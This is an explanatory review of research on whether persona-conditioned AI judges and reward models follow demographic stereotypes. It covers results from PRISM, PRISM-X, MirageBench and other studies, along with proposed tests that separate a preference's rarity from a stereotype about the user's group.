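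### What strangers can tell from a persona

Dong and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to "persona sparsity", meaning that a persona often lacks the facts needed to judge what the person prefers. For example, it is hard to predict someone's favourite drink from the fact that they are a doctor.

To test whether people could do better, 30 Americans made 300 of the survey predictions, with three people judging each one from the same kind of persona. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference of three questions. Individual annotators averaged 59.6%. This supports the sparsity explanation, because GPT-4 did about as well as people with the same facts. It is weaker evidence about preferences between responses, since the human test used only survey questions. The annotators may also have shared some of the model's stereotypes.

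The researchers then asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. On PRISM, GPT-4 gave a high certainty rating to 120 of 991 pairs and judged 90.8% of them correctly, compared with 70.3% of the rest. On the survey questions, it judged 80.4% correctly when its certainty was high and 60.2% otherwise. GPT-3.5's certainty did not indicate its accuracy on the survey questions, where it did slightly worse when its certainty was high.

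A judge can be highly certain even when the persona is uninformative. When GPT-4 was given only the participant's religion, the number of survey answers it was confident about fell from 480 to 10, as it should if certainty reflects how much the persona reveals. But on PRISM the number fell only from 120 to 92, and 88% of those confident choices were right. Dong and colleagues explain that one PRISM response is often so much better than the other that the persona hardly matters. A certainty threshold on such data mostly selects easy pairs, and a judge could meet it without any information about the user.

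The same problem makes it hard to rank the attributes. GPT-4's overall accuracy on PRISM, calculated from the counts in the paper, was about 73% with all nine facts, 71% with education, location and ethnicity, and 73% with religion alone. These differences are too small to show that any attribute matters more than another. On the survey questions, accuracy fell more steadily, from 63% with the full persona to 61% with those three facts and 59% with religion alone.

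### Demographics compared with self-description

PRISM participants also described their values and how they wanted an AI system to respond. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave this information to OpenAI's o3 model, which acted as a judge on 15% of the PRISM data. The outcome was again a preference between two responses.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
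| Self-description | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| Importance the user gives to qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.63% |
| Persona that the judge inferred first | 64.02% |
| User's requirements for an AI's responses | 64.24% |
| Inferred persona, requirements and importance ratings together | 66.17% |

Demographics and self-descriptions were almost equally useful. This is weak evidence that a user's own words are no more useful than their group, because the paper's example of a self-description, about valuing honesty and integrity, describes the user rather than the responses they want. The requirements, which are stated preferences, helped about twice as much as demographics but still added less than two points. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the user asks for kind, respectful and truthful responses. Nearly everyone wants these, so the requirement would rarely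 help a judge choose between two reasonable answers.

The figures are averages over five runs, and the paper gives no margin of error for this comparison. In its main results for AI judges on PRISM, the standard errors were between about 0.5 and 0.9 points. The 0.12-point gap between demographics and self-descriptions is therefore too small to be meaningful, and even the benefit of the stated requirements is uncertain.

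Demographics helped even less on a version of PRISM filtered to keep difficult pairs on which users' tastes matter. They raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 52.0% to 53.0%, and of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 54.0% to 54.2%. With examples of the user's earlier choices, the two judges reached 56.2% and 57.1%.

A reward model trained on choices pooled from the whole PRISM population, without personas, reached 63.3% at the smaller size and 63.4% at the larger. Training on the population's general preferences therefore helped much more than giving an untrained judge any demographic profile. P-GenRM, which is trained to infer each user's criteria before scoring, improved on the pooled model by only two to three points.

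### Testing personalised responses on the people themselves

Predicting a person's past choice is easier than writing something that person will like. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original PRISM study. Each participant talked to four anonymous models and compared their responses. The models wrote responses, so the experiment tested reward models only indirectly, but it measured the real preferences of the people for whom the responses were personalised.

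One model was a standard Llama assistant. Another had a written profile of the participant in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on PRISM preferences, the first on everyone's pooled choices and the second with an added numerical representation of each user, learned from that user's choices.

Half of the written profiles contained only demographics. The other half added a GPT-4o summary of the participant's stated preferences, earlier conversations and ratings. Kirk and colleagues found minimal differences between the two versions. Because the summaries also included the demographics, the experiment cannot show how well the participants' own descriptions would have worked alone. The profiles were also two years old, and the researchers varied model size as well, which left only about 130 participants for each combination of model size and profile type.

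Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard assistant and to the one with a written profile. The individually tuned model was only slightly better than the model trained on pooled choices, much as P-GenRM was only slightly better than the pooled reward model. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may have come from behavior that pleases almost anyone in a short conversation, since the fine-tuned models wrote longer responses, flattered users more and did more to build a relationship with them.

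In a survey, participants were more favourable to personalisation based on their stated preferences or judgments than to personalisation inferred from their demographics, chat history or psychological profile.

### Which facts predict survey answers

Surveys allow a wider comparison of attributes because respondents answer hundreds of questions, and a researcher can use some answers to predict others. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* compares ways of choosing five facts for a persona. In the study, six language models predict answers to 20 questions from each of four American and German surveys.

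Choosing the facts whose answers correlated most strongly with the target question worked best. Asking a language model which facts would be useful worked less well, and its choices often varied between runs. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent of the six models, picked its most frequent choice for a question in only about 58% of runs on average. A model's choice of attributes is therefore a poor substitute for data on which ones matter. The experiment did not test demographics alone, so it cannot show how much they contributed compared with attitudes or behaviour.

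Personas were most useful for questions on which people disagreed. When most people agree, a model's default answer is often already close to the majority view, and persona details may only push it away. The study cites earlier work in which persona variables usually explained less than 10% of the variation in people's annotations.

The outcome here was the distribution of answers across the whole survey population, which says little about individuals. Suppose again that 70% of 72-year-olds want plain steps and 30% want terse commands. A model that assigned plain steps to a random 70% would reproduce the distribution perfectly, but the share of users for whom it was right would on average be only

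$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

If 70% of users prefer plain steps, a model that gave everyone plain steps would be right for those users but get the distribution of preferences badly wrong. A method that improves population predictions could therefore make a reward model's individual judgments worse.

Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025), in *PHORECAST*, compared model predictions with each person's answers. They showed public health posters to about 1,100 Americans, who rated their worry, guilt, motivation and other reactions on a nine-point scale. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama that can read images to predict these ratings.

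| Information about the person | Exactly right | Within two points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 30.6% | 74.9% |
| Five broad personality traits | 30.9% | 74.2% |
| Full personality profile | 32.5% | 77.7% |
| Full personality profile and demographics | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| Opinions on the health topic before seeing the poster | 32.5% | 80.1% |

The full personality profile included 15 narrower traits, such as anxiety and trust, and a measure of how much control people feel they have over their lives. This profile beat demographics by 2.8 points on the looser measure and 1.9 points on exact answers. The five broad traits alone did no better than demographics, so the advantage came from the added detail. Adding demographics to the full profile improved the looser measure by only 0.4 points.

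Accuracy within two points is a generous measure on a nine-point scale. In a related test by Qadri and colleagues, random guesses fell within two points 65.6% of the time. Among the demographic attributes, removing education lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, while removing gender, race or religion lowered it by at most 0.15, though the remaining facts may have partly made up for what was removed. The model was trained to predict emotional reactions to posters, so the ranking of attributes is a weak guide to what an off-the-shelf reward model would use.

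### Which groups a demographic prompt helps

An average gain can also combine benefits for some groups with losses for others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this with 23 open-weight AI judges. The judges rated how offensive, polite or intimate single texts were on a five-point scale, either without a profile or from the perspective of someone with a given gender, age, race or education. The researchers then compared these ratings with those of annotators from each group.

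They compared whole distributions because averages can conceal disagreement. Four men rated one Reddit comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. If $p_j$ is the share of a judge's probability on rating *j* and $q_j$ the share of annotators who chose that rating, the similarity between them is

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|\sum_{j \le k}p_j - \sum_{j \le k}q_j\right|.$$

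The sum measures how far the ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the men and women in this example, so their similarity is 0.75 even though their averages are equal.

Without a profile, the judges generally matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than other educational groups. The effect of adding a profile depended on whether the judge had gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In models without this training, profiles on average moved judgments toward the real labels of every group shown. In instruction-tuned models, profiles moved judgments toward the labels of white annotators, men, and people with college degrees or a high-school education or less, but away from those of Black, Asian and female annotators and people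 with graduate degrees.

The largest average loss for any single attribute was 0.033, for Black annotators. Most of it came from offensiveness ratings, where the loss was 0.074. The loss on intimacy was 0.018, and profiles did not harm any minority group on politeness.

To see why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how much each group actually differed from the average annotator with how much the profile changed the judge's average rating. These are the results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

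| Group | Real difference from average | Change in instruction-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The paper concludes that profiles activate stereotypes about who takes offence. The strongest support is that a woman's profile raised the judges' ratings even though women's own ratings barely differed from the average.

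The result for Black annotators is harder to interpret because the judges moved in the right direction but too far, which alone would not have made them less accurate. If a judge without a profile rated offensiveness *b* too high for the average annotator, its error for Black annotators would be $b - 0.052$ before the profile and $b + 0.028$ afterwards. The profile would nearly halve the error if *b* were zero, and would increase it only if *b* were above 0.012. Part of the loss for Black annotators may therefore come from judges that were already too harsh toward every text. This calculation uses average ratings, while the similarity score uses whole distributions, but the researchers found the same dependence on the starting point for politeness. There, the judges began far too low, so higher ratings improved the match even though only five of 11 profiles moved the judges in the direction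 of the group's real difference.

These stereotypes would affect a reward model's preferences only if the profile lowered one response's score more than another's, because shifting every score equally leaves the margins between them the same. For example, a woman's profile might make a judge prefer a cautious joke to a blunt one, even if most women prefer the blunt one.

### Better on average, worse for some individuals

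The same problem can occur within a group. Suppose that 100 users aged 72 ask the laptop question, and that 70 want plain steps and 30 want commands. A judge that isn't given their age relies on clues in their writing and chooses correctly for 40 of the 70 and 25 of the 30, or 65 in all. Given their age as well, it picks plain steps for everyone and is right for 70. Accuracy rises by five points, but 25 people who wanted commands and would have received them no longer do.

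Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that demographic profiles often have this kind of effect. They had seven language models answer 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of 1,000 real respondents. The profiles gave each respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. For each respondent, they correlated the model's answers with the person's own, then averaged these correlations.

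To measure whether individuality survived, they grouped respondents by attribute and took the median answer to each question as the group's centre. Let $M_u$ be the model's answers for person *u*, $H_u$ the person's real answers and $C_g$ the centre of their group. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom

$$\lVert M_u - C_g \rVert < \lVert H_u - C_g \rVert,$$

which means that the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own were. Replacing the model's answers with those of another random member of the group gives a rate of about 50%.

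| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Homogenisation rate with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |

Profiles raised the average correlation for five of the seven models. The largest gains were in models that did poorly without a profile, so the profile may have corrected their general errors as well as providing information about the respondent. The best score with a profile, 0.617, was only slightly above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5 7B achieved by giving every respondent the same default answers.

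Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the homogenisation depended on demographics, shuffling the group labels among respondents 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If a model's answers were merely bland, they should have been about as close to the centres of the shuffled groups as to those of the real ones. For the five models that gained from profiles, the real rate exceeded at least 95% of the shuffled rates for each of the six attributes.

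The test is good evidence that these models' answers followed the demographic groups, but it doesn't show that the models discarded individual opinions, because the profiles contained only demographics. If someone knows only a person's group, guessing the group's median minimises the average absolute error, and a model that did this perfectly would have a homogenisation rate of nearly 100%. A low rate isn't necessarily good either, because poor answers can be far from both the person and the group. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate and also the lowest correlation with a profile.

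The rate also doesn't directly measure how alike the answers are. Without a profile, every respondent received the same answers, yet the rate was only about 50%. Zhong and colleagues also define a variance ratio, which measures this more directly by dividing the spread of a model's answers within a group by the spread of the real answers. For a reward model, the ratio would compare how much margins vary among users of the same age with how much those users' real preferences vary. The test would be fair only if the personas included something besides age that could explain the variation.

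The PRISM-X experiment found a similar gap between averages and individuals in predicting which responses people prefer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile from the original study. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did. But they were much less consistent with individuals' judgments than people were with their own, and they differed from one another much less than the real participants did. A developer could have used them to choose the most popular model, but not to predict reliably which response a particular participant would prefer.

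## What happens when a stated preference contradicts the stereotype?

A reward model that relies on group averages does the most harm to people who differ from their group, such as a 72-year-old who asks for terse commands. Researchers have studied several versions of this conflict, mostly in language models that write text or answer questions. The person states a view in some tests, hints at a preference in others, and in one states their identity rather than a preference.

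### Liberals who want a bigger military

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked models to write as a person who belongs to a particular group and holds a particular opinion, such as a political liberal who wants a much larger US military. They took the groups and opinions from Pew Research Center surveys. They called a persona incongruous if respondents in the group were less likely than others to hold the opinion, so they didn't have to guess which combinations go against expectations.

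The researchers used three pairs of groups (liberals and conservatives, white and Black people, men and women). For each pair, they chose 20 opinions on which the two groups differed widely. They excluded opinions held by fewer than 25% or more than 75% of all respondents, or by fewer than 5% of either group. The remaining combinations of group and opinion are fairly ordinary. By their count, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

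Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the persona's opinion or its opposite. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its judgments closely matched those of human annotators. The steerability score is the share of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

| Topic of the opinion | Opinion alone | With a group likelier to hold it | With a group less likely to hold it |
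|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The last two columns differ by 9.7 percentage points on average. Naming a group that fits the opinion hardly changed the score, while naming one that conflicts with it lowered the score on every topic. In politics, the share of statements supporting the wrong side rose from about 8% to 24%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the group's typical views, even when the prompt states the opposite.

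The political gap is the largest, at 16.6 points, but it is the least like a demographic stereotype. "Liberal" already describes a person's opinions, so a liberal who wants a bigger military has given the model two conflicting pieces of evidence about their politics, while a woman who doubts that female leaders would improve life for everyone has given only one. The gaps for race (7.9 points) and gender (4.7) are therefore more like the case of the 72-year-old.

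These models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the most steerable, had almost no gap on race or gender but a gap of 16.5 points on politics. It is also uncertain how far a weakness in writing carries over to judging. When the models answered the original survey questions themselves, they chose the side they wrote for more reliably only 51.5% of the time, so their choices among answers barely predicted their writing.

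### Preferences that users only hint at

Real users often reveal what they like without saying so. For *PERSONAMEM-V2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated long chat histories covering 1,000 invented users and more than 20,000 preferences. A user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions what they eat. At the end of the history, the user asks a new question, and the model must give a response that suits them. In the multiple-choice version, all four options are reasonable but only one fits the user, so guessing would score 25%.

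Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write a persona's preference, then showed it the preference alone and asked what kind of person was likely to hold it. A guess that resembled the persona confirmed the preference as stereotypical, and one that went against the persona confirmed it as anti-stereotypical. These labels therefore reflect GPT-5's associations, which may differ from the public's. All six models in the test also came from OpenAI, so they may share these associations more than other companies' models would.

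| Type of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Anti-stereotypical | 33.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what is typical of a population instead of on the individual's behaviour. They had filtered out questions that a model could answer without the history, so the stereotypical questions weren't simply easier to guess. Cutting the histories from 128,000 tokens (word fragments) to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations didn't significantly improve accuracy, which suggests that the models had more trouble interpreting the clues than finding them.

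A conversation history can contain more clues to a stereotypical preference than to an anti-stereotypical one. If a user is a retired farmer, every conversation that touches on farming or retirement also hints at what retired farmers tend to like, while an anti-stereotypical preference may appear only once. Even an ideal reader would so do better on the stereotypical preferences. The drop from neutral to anti-stereotypical preferences is better evidence of reliance on stereotypes, because it suggests that the other clues misled the models. The evidence would be stronger still if the models' wrong answers were mostly the stereotypical ones.

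The 33.0% also doesn't measure how often models ignore an explicit statement. A model could often fail to infer a preference from a hint about diet in an email, yet rarely disregard a request like "Just give me the commands" by giving a gentle explanation.

### When the facts about a user are surprising

Models can also assume less about a user who contradicts a stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures how often models make claims about users that the evidence doesn't support. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, divided equally into stereotypical, neutral and counter-stereotypical personas. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, but the models see only three facts. For one counter-stereotypical user, a male kindergarten teacher, the facts are that a student learned to tie their shoes, he knitted a scarf for his girlfriend, and he lifted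 500 pounds.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote a dating profile for each user, described the user's home and did four similar tasks. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes. It counted claims as unsupported if they rested on a stereotype or had no basis.

| Persona | Claims based on a stereotype | Claims with no basis | All unsupported claims |
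|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

The rate of unsupported claims was 7.8 points lower for counter-stereotypical personas than for stereotypical ones, and it was lowest for counter-stereotypical personas in all 12 models. For neutral personas, which have no obvious stereotype to fit, the rate was less than one point lower than for stereotypical ones. Sun and colleagues treat the 7.8-point gap as evidence that stereotypes contribute to unsupported claims. But if fitting a stereotype prompted the extra claims, the neutral personas should also have had a much lower rate than the stereotypical ones.

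The stereotype explanation could still hold if models infer traits from group membership for nearly every persona. Even a neutral persona has an occupation, and a model may infer that an accountant's home is tidy. A surprising fact, such as a teacher lifting 500 pounds, would suppress these inferences, which would otherwise operate equally for the other two groups.

The surprising facts may also contain more information. A model can infer both a hobby and a relationship from the scarf, so more of the dating profile can rest on evidence. This would help explain why claims with no basis, which by definition don't come from a stereotype, also fell, by 2.4 points from the neutral to the counter-stereotypical personas. The three groups contain different people with different facts, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. A better test would keep the scarf and the weightlifting and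 change only the user's occupation or gender.

A lower rate of unsupported claims doesn't mean the models understood unusual users better. The measure counts unsupported guesses whether or not they are true, and a stereotyped guess is more likely to be false for someone who defies the stereotype. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that statements written for incongruous personas exaggerated the group's typical features less (0.114 against 0.146 on their scale) but contradicted the persona's stated opinion more often.

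### Hobbies that conflict with a stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* comes closer to testing a stereotype against an explicit statement, but the statement is about the user's identity rather than a preference. In its simulated conversations, the user opens by naming their age, gender, race or economic status. They then make six requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits typical of a different group. For example, a man might ask about clothing design.

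The study examined how three open models represented the user by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicted the user's group from a model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probe on opening messages that contained no stereotyped topics and either named a group or gave no information about the user's group.

In Gemma 2 9B, the stereotyped topics outweighed the stated identity for several groups, including non-binary users, white users, and users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. For these groups, the probe detected the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust overall, but the probe still detected the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of its conversations.

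A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. When users asked outright what their gender or race was, the models rarely named the stereotyped group. Gemma's behaviour changed more when users made indirect requests, such as for advice or a story in which their background mattered. The stereotyped gender appeared in an additional 8% to 26% of its answers, compared with conversations on neutral topics.

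In the laptop example, Gemma inferred a group from the user's interests. The worry about a reward model is the reverse, that it infers a preference from the user's group. A model might misjudge a man's gender because he likes clothing design and still follow every request he makes.

As a partial remedy, the researchers multiplied the same probe's weights for the stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the model's activations. With this change, the stated group was the model's top prediction by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. When the factor was too large, the model's answers contained only the group's name.

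The method mostly failed when users hadn't stated an identity. Pushing the activations toward "no information" generally left the stereotype in answers to indirect requests and made the stereotyped group appear in them more often. Steering a reward model this way could also backfire. Strengthening the representation of "72" might give age more influence over the score, when the request for terse commands needs strengthening instead.

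### Are rare preferences simply harder?

Preferences that go against a stereotype are often uncommon in general, and models may do badly on any uncommon preference. Suppose that 85% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and that a reward model can't tell users apart. The Bradley–Terry margin that best fits their choices is

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73,$$

and the model gives it to everyone. It is then right for every user in the majority and wrong for every user in the minority, without having learned a stereotype about anyone.

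Because A has about 5.7 times as many supporters, the model should switch from A to B only if the user's history is more than 5.7 times as likely for someone who prefers B as for someone who prefers A. A hint in an email may fall short of that, so even an ideal model would make more mistakes about rare preferences when it has only hints. An explicit request would be enough if it were as strong as the one in the earlier Bayes' rule example, which was 20 times as likely to come from someone who meant it.

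*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in reward models. The study adapted two datasets so that some preferences were rare. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are the least common. In DSP, each user has one of five types of preference, and three of these are minority types, each held by 5% of users. The personalised reward models learned about users from their identities and histories, with no description of any demographic group. These are the accuracies for two existing personalisation methods (GPO and P-RLHF), a standard reward model, and Zhao and colleagues' method.

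| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

An accuracy of 31.5% is much worse than guessing. On DSP, the standard reward model tended to choose what the majority wanted even when the minority wanted the opposite. GPO did little better, although it is designed to adapt to different users. These models received no demographic descriptions, so the same scores on a test with counter-stereotypical personas would not be enough to show that a model was following a demographic stereotype.

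The rare preferences were not especially hard to learn. When Zhao and colleagues continued training the P-RLHF model on minority users alone, its accuracy for them rose to 86.7% on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP, while its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5% and 49.4%. So the problem in ordinary training is that the majority supplies most of the examples and therefore influences the model most. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's margins for that group's users. It improved on P-RLHF for both minorities without reducing accuracy for the majorities, but it was still less accurate for the minorities than for the majorities.

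The users in Personal-LLM are simulated, and their tastes come from a combination of reward models, according to Jiang and colleagues. The results therefore show how scarcity in the training data can affect a reward model, but not how large the effect is among real users.

Stating the user's preferences may not prevent this drift toward popular choices. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) describes "group preference collapse" in models that answer questions about images. In one example, models predicted that users liked yoga, the most popular choice, even though the prompt listed other preferences. The researchers measured collapse by asking yes-or-no questions about items outside a user's stated preferences. They counted a collapse when the model said the user would like an item that was more popular than one the user actually liked.

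Without further training, all nine models tested had collapse rates between 50% and 72%. The rate for one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, fell from 62% to 34% with full retraining and to 12% with PrefMoE, which represents what users have in common separately from how each one differs.

These rates are weaker evidence than they appear that the models favour popular items. If 60% of the questions involved an item more popular than the comparison item, a model that answered yes to every question would have a collapse rate of 60% without favouring popular items. To rule this out, a tester would need to compare how often the model wrongly accepts popular and unpopular items. The prompts for the untrained models also included a description of the user, so stereotypes may have contributed to some of the errors.

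Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that rarity isn't the whole explanation. They tested each opinion alone, with a group more likely to hold it, and with a group less likely to hold it. Each opinion is equally rare or awkward in all three conditions, so its overall popularity can't explain the 9.7-point gap. MirageBench and the dataset of Jiang and colleagues lack this control because they compare different facts or preferences.

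Liu and colleagues can't rule out that the models had trouble with unfamiliar combinations. They define an incongruous persona as one that combines a group with an opinion less common in that group, and such people probably appear less often in training text too. The gap in politics tended to be larger for opinions on which the groups differed more, but either stronger stereotypes or less familiar combinations could explain that.

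### A test that separates rarity from stereotype

None of these six studies gave a reward model a persona whose explicit request contradicted a stereotype about its group. Zhao and colleagues tested reward models but didn't give them demographic descriptions, and the other five studies tested models that write or choose answers. These results make it plausible, but don't show, that a reward model would favour the gentle explanation for the 72-year-old who asks for commands.

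A failure on that persona alone would not show which bias caused it. If most users of every age prefer plain steps, a bias toward popular answers and a stereotype about age would both lead the model to choose the gentle explanation. The 24-year-old who asks for plain steps is more informative, because only the stereotype would then lead the model to the wrong answer. The table shows how each bias would affect the chance of a correct judgment.

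| Persona | Bias toward popular answers | Stereotype about age |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 72, asks for plain steps | Helps | Helps |
| Aged 72, asks for commands | Hurts | Hurts |
| Aged 24, asks for plain steps | Helps | Hurts |
| Aged 24, asks for commands | Hurts | Helps |

Changing the persona's age while keeping the request fixed removes the effect of popularity, as long as popularity adds the same amount to the margin at both ages. The effect remains if a tester only compares 72-year-olds who want plain steps with 72-year-olds who want commands.

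The tester could use a leap-day birthday to check whether the scorer has trouble with unfamiliar combinations. People born on 29 February who want terminal commands are rare, but nobody expects the date to affect how someone uses a laptop. If adding the birthday weakens the scorer's response to the request as much as adding the age does, unfamiliarity is enough to explain the effect. If only the age weakens it, and consistently moves the margin toward the gentle explanation, the stereotype is the more likely cause.

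For a stricter test, the tester could use survey data to select combinations of group and preference that are equally uncommon among respondents, then ask separate raters which ones contradict a familiar stereotype. If the reward model followed the stated preference less often when it contradicted a stereotype than when it didn't, rarity could not explain the difference.

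## Do persona benchmarks themselves reward stereotypes?

A benchmark can only measure accuracy if someone has decided which response each persona would prefer. When these answers are real people's choices, as in PRISM, a reward model that follows stereotypes loses points on every user whose choice differs from their group's stereotype. But many benchmarks use invented personas, who can't be asked what they prefer. If a language model writes the persona, tailors a response to it and then plays the persona to choose between responses, the same assumptions about the persona's group can enter at all three steps.

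In the laptop example, the model might give a 72-year-old woman a preference for her garden over her computer, write the gentle explanation for her, and then mark it as the answer she prefers. A reward model with the same stereotype would always agree with the answer key.

Such a key can even rank scorers in the wrong order. Suppose it marks the gentle explanation as correct for all 100 users aged 72, when 70 want it and 30 want commands. A scorer that always picks the explanation gets 100% on the benchmark but is right for 70 users. Another scorer uses clues in each user's messages and is right for 90% of each group. It picks the explanation for 63 of the 70 and 3 of the 30, so it gets 66% on the benchmark.

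### A persona built from census records

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built the 1,586 personas in *PERSONA* starting from the US Census Bureau's survey records of individual people. GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of these initial profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then drew personality scores at random from published frequencies, took quirks and values from a hand-written list, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended details such as lifestyle.

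One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines. She is a Democrat, extremely extraverted and outdoorsy, and spends her free time gardening or reading. Her profile doesn't include what she wants from an AI's response, and none of the 33 possible attributes covers this, so whoever labels her preferences has to infer them.

Random sampling can produce people who don't fit a stereotype, such as a 73-year-old who is extremely open to new experiences. The steps that use GPT-4 carry more risk of stereotyping, because its consistency check could remove unusual but real kinds of people, and it could fill in details that fit the stereotype of the persona's group. The paper reports no test for either effect.

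Castricato and colleagues did block another shortcut by pairing personas with questions at random. Otherwise, a model might learn which groups tend to raise a topic and adopt those groups' opinions whenever it came up.

### Tailored against untailored responses

The questions came from PRISM. GPT-4 first answered each one without seeing a persona, then criticised and rewrote its answer to suit a given persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite, which gave them 317,200 labelled pairs. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. This shows that GPT-4 can recognise which answer it tailored to the persona, but not that a person with that profile would like it.

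A scorer could match this key without identifying the persona's preferences, because a response tailored to anyone might look better than an untailored one. An even simpler shortcut is to pick the shorter response. The prompt told GPT-4 that every persona "prefers short answers" and that the rewrite must be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 always complied, this shortcut would give the right answer every time.

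*PersonaFeedback* offers evidence of what reward models learn from such pairs. It trained three small reward models on 10,000 pairs in which GPT-4o-mini had written the preferred response with the persona and the rejected one without it, plus 3,632 pairs about general helpfulness. It compared these models with ones trained on the helpfulness pairs alone.

Human annotators labelled the test pairs, which have three levels of difficulty. In easy pairs, the worse response is generic or doesn't fit the persona. Medium and hard pairs contain two responses of similar quality, and annotators agreed less about the hard ones. The table shows accuracy on questions written for a specific persona.

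| Base model | Easy, helpfulness pairs only | Easy, with persona pairs | Hard, helpfulness pairs only | Hard, with persona pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.6% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.6% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 71.7% | 88.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

The persona pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points on easy comparisons, about 7 points on medium ones and 2 to 4 points on hard ones. We would expect this pattern if the reward models had mostly learned to tell tailored responses from generic ones. Hard pairs also leave less room for improvement, because the human annotators often disagreed about them.

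Detail is another clue to the right answer. The researchers found that in 84% of easy pairs on specific questions, the preferred response was the one an existing reward model rated as more verbose. The same model's ordinary judgments, made with the persona, were right only 76.8% of the time. On hard pairs, verbosity identified the preferred response 61% of the time. In PERSONA, by contrast, the preferred response is supposed to be shorter, so changing how strongly a reward model favors length could raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on the other.

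These shortcuts show that a model can score highly without understanding the persona, though they aren't stereotypes. Still, language models in *PersonaFeedback* consistently did better with the full profile than without it. That comparison removes the entire profile, so it can't show whether the benefit came from the persona's tastes or demographics.

One of the paper's examples treats a group tendency as good personalisation. A user from Northeast China asks what to eat after skiing. The system retrieves only information about a fat-loss diet from the user's records, so the researchers say it can't give advice suited to the cold or to regional eating habits. The cold is relevant to any skier there, but the researchers assume that this user eats like other people from the region. The diet may be better evidence of what the user wants.

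### People playing the persona

Human labels don't remove the problem if the annotators are also guessing. In *PersonaFeedback*, nine people simulated the user described in each profile, and their majority choice became the correct answer. The researchers created the test's 200 personas by expanding 20 real profiles with combinations of habits, tastes and social details.

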